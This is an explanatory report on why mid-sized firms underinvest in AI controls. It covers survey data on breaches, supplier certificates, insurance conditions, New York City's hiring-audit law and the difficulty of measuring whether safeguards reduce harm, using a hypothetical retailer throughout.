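Most failures cost the firm very little. In DSIT's survey, the median cost of a company's most disruptive cyber breach or attack was £0 overall and £30 for medium and large firms. The worst-hit 5% of medium and large firms reported costs of £10,000 or more. These figures are respondents' own estimates and mostly concern phishing emails, but they help explain why a finance director might turn down three weeks of testing.

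Suppose a full round of tests costs Brennick €5,000 in staff time each year and would prevent a fault that has a 2% annual chance of costing €300,000. The expected loss is €6,000 a year, so the tests are worth doing. But in 49 years out of 50, the fault wouldn't have happened anyway, so the finance director would see the €5,000 expense and no benefit. A written policy costs less, and Brennick can show it to customers straight away.

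Some of the harm also falls on other people. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she is too late to return a lamp, she loses her refund and Brennick keeps the sale, which may slightly improve its sales figures. Unless she complains, the company has no financial reason to look for the error.

An expensive incident can change this. More than half of the breached organisations in IBM's study planned to invest in AI security and governance tools afterwards. Those plans may not be carried out, and IBM sells such tools, but managers plausibly respond more readily to a breach than to a forecast.

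### Who is responsible inside the firm

In 2026, IBM asked for the first time whether governance and security teams coordinated their oversight of AI, and 19% of breached organisations said they did. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) quotes IBM's warning that poor coordination could cause "blind spots, policy conflicts, and slower response times". ComplexDiscovery points out that respondents could tick several practices from a list, so the other 81% did not necessarily lack this coordination.

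The finding is hard to apply to a company like Brennick, which has no governance team. The same IT manager might write the AI policy and look after security. The more important division there is between IT and the rest of the business. Customer service knows the returns policy, IT runs the chatbot, and the sales director promised a launch date. Each could reasonably assume somebody else had checked the chatbot's answers.

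Senior managers' interest in security doesn't determine who is responsible for it. In DSIT's survey, 92% of medium firms said cyber security was a high priority for senior management, but only 52% had a board member responsible for it. An interviewee at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business described a new customer-records system that didn't support multi-factor authentication. The interviewee had the expertise to spot the problem and raised it during installation, but couldn't stop the company from adopting the system.

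Lack of staff probably explains most of the difference between medium and large firms. Large firms also lack AI controls, but weak incentives and unclear responsibility seem to matter more there than staffing. Dependence on suppliers matters most for bought software, because the customer can't add a control.

### Why a mid-sized firm might do better

Grant Throrton argues that mid-market companies can move faster because they have fewer layers of management. That speed should help with safety as well as sales. Brennick has three AI systems, so it could list them all in a morning, while a multinational might need months. Its managing director could make someone responsible for the chatbot and have them start the same day.

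The survey doesn't show that firms use this advantage for safety. Only 12% of the mid-market companies had developed and tested a plan for AI incidents, compared with 28% in the next revenue band and 38% of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. Mid-market companies were also the least likely to be very confident of passing an independent audit of their AI governance, though the gap was smaller (18%, compared with 27% in the next band and 20% of the largest companies). Grant Thornton sells help with AI governance, and it doesn't give the number of respondents in each band, so small differences may mean little.

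Quick decisions can also lead to mistakes, because a managing director who can approve a safeguard quickly can approve an untested agent just as fast. Having few systems is a more dependable advantage, because it reduces the safety work whatever the managers decide.

### Questionnaires and certificates

Large customers can press their suppliers to improve security. In DSIT's survey, 41% of large businesses required suppliers to hold some security standard or accreditation, up from 21% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of small businesses (10 to 49 staff) with Cyber Essentials, a certificate backed by the British government, rose from 5% to 12%. One small technology company told researchers it was looking into the certificate "purely because clients are asking for it". Customer demands may have contributed to the rise, but the survey doesn't show what caused it.

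The effect depends on what the customer asks for. If a hotel chain asks Brennick in a questionnaire whether it has an AI policy, Brennick will write one. If the chain asks for the date and result of the last test of the agent's off switch, Brennick has to run a test. Badly chosen questions could therefore widen the gap between policies and controls.

The two versions of Cyber Essentials illustrate the difference. The more demanding version, Plus, includes an external technical assessment. A large property company told DSIT's researchers that it required Plus from new suppliers because the result was "not just self-reported". Only 2% of all businesses and 12% of large ones said they met the Plus standard.

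AI has no equally simple equivalent of Cyber Essentials, since ISO/IEC 42001 auditors don't have to test a chatbot's answers. A certificate's requirements also have to fit the business. One manufacturer said its machines relied on old software that could never comply with Cyber Essentials.

### Insurers' conditions and exclusions

An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has more reason than most customers to check a firm's controls. In DSIT's survey, 61% of medium businesses had some insurance against cyber risks, though only 24% had a dedicated policy. One charity said cover would be "prohibitively expensive" without Cyber Essentials. An interviewee who handled security alone at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business valued the insurer's advice. Insurers could therefore supply some of the expertise mid-sized firms lack. But these are individual interviews, and neither concerned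 cover for AI mistakes.

An insurer might require Brennick to have a daily cap on its agent's refunds and a tested way to switch the agent off. Brennick would have a strong reason to describe its controls accurately, because an insurer may refuse to pay a claim if the customer misdescribed them. But insurers need records of past losses to decide which controls justify a discount, and most AI failures at ordinary firms never reach a public record.

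Insurers can also decline to cover the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An exclusion leaves the firm to pay for its own failures, which should encourage it to prevent them, but only if it knows about the exclusion. In DSIT's survey, 39% of uninsured businesses said one reason was that they weren't aware of cyber insurance.

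### Safer defaults

Better defaults would help firms that have neither specialists nor time. Two-factor authentication is slightly more common than a formal policy among medium firms, probably because software companies built it into their products and often require it. Suppliers could build controls into agents in the same way. A new agent account might start with permission to read orders but not to cancel them, keep a log of every action, and stop after a set amount of refunds until a person raises the limit.

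Cobbe and colleagues observe that a few large providers serve millions of customers. Changing one provider's default settings could therefore reach more companies than years of guidance. Guidance has had limited effect. Among British businesses that had seen official cyber security advice, 46% said they had done nothing in response.

Because of the same concentration, a bad default spreads as widely as a good one. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to prefer settings that make a product easy to start using. They can't choose limits that depend on each customer's business. A €500 daily cap on refunds might suit a lighting retailer, but a travel agency's agent would hit it early in the morning.

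### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws on workplace AI for which researchers have studied compliance. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers older scoring software as well as newer AI, and many of the employers studied are large.

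For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, as a job applicant would, in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After the researchers checked the results and emailed employers, the study had found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%). These included 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

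This doesn't mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because it applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule human judgement. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a firm is breaking the law or is exempt.

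In a later study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for longer and found more. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, including reports for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though much of it may fall outside the law.

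The published audit results look suspiciously good. An audit compares how often a tool selects different groups. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. *Null Compliance* found only nine of 386 published ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall short, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Gerchick and colleagues say that many tools could fall below 0.8 once the analysis accounts for applicants whose sex or race is missing from the data.

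Employers had a reason to keep bad results private. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A lawsuit could cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise an employer not to publish.

The risk of a fine was also low. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement. The city had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. Enforcement relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about AI hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the right department.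 The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

New York's experience suggests that an AI law would probably work better if it based its scope on what a tool does, required firms to file results in a central register, and let the regulator inspect without waiting for a complaint. California's new rules on automated decisions repeat part of the problem, because they don't apply if a manager properly weighs the software's output, and a job applicant can't easily check whether that happened.

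### Do firms with more controls suffer less harm?

Nobody seems to have shown how much a typical set of AI controls reduces harm across companies. Sensible controls probably do some good, and for some it is obvious how. For example, code that caps refunds at €500 a day limits what a thief can take.

The most relevant figures come from IBM's study, in which organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work had average breach costs of $4 million, compared with $5.93 million for those that used none. Controls on who can access which systems were associated with costs about $226,000 lower. As ComplexDiscovery explains, the study did not account for how well organisations ran security overall. A company with a large, skilled security team may buy more tools and also contain breaches faster for other reasons. IBM's sample was also not random, and the researchers estimated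 costs instead of taking them from financial records.

IBM reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls, but this figure needs a comparison group. IBM also reports that 40% of all the organisations studied used such controls. If the two questions measured the same thing, about half of the organisations without an AI-related breach lacked them too. The large gap between the two groups fits the idea that access controls prevent breaches. But after a breach, managers are more likely to say that their controls weren't "proper", and companies that hardly use AI have less for an attacker to breach.

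Better monitoring can make a careful firm look worse. Suppose Brennick's chatbot gives 200 wrong answers a month. Brennick starts reading a tenth of all conversations and fixes what it finds, which cuts the number to 100. It will still record about ten wrong answers a month. A competitor whose chatbot gives 200 wrong answers a month relies on complaints. If one affected customer in 50 complains, the competitor records only four, despite making twice as many errors as Brennick.

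The same problem may affect official statistics. In DSIT's survey, 65% of medium businesses identified a cyber breach or attack in the past year, compared with 46% of small ones. DSIT suggests smaller organisations may be worse at noticing breaches. Penalties from a regulator or insurer based on the number of incidents a firm recorded would therefore give the firm a reason to stop looking for them.

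A fair test requires looking for errors equally hard with and without the control. Brennick could switch a new filter on in randomly chosen weeks and ask a reviewer who doesn't know which weeks were chosen to read a random sample of conversations. But if the filter cut errors from 2% to 1%, Brennick would need about 2,300 conversations from each kind of week to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reading them all at a minute each would take about 77 hours. A supplier could spread the work over thousands of customers by turning a safeguard on for a random half of new accounts, with their agreement, and checking the same number of conversations in both groups.
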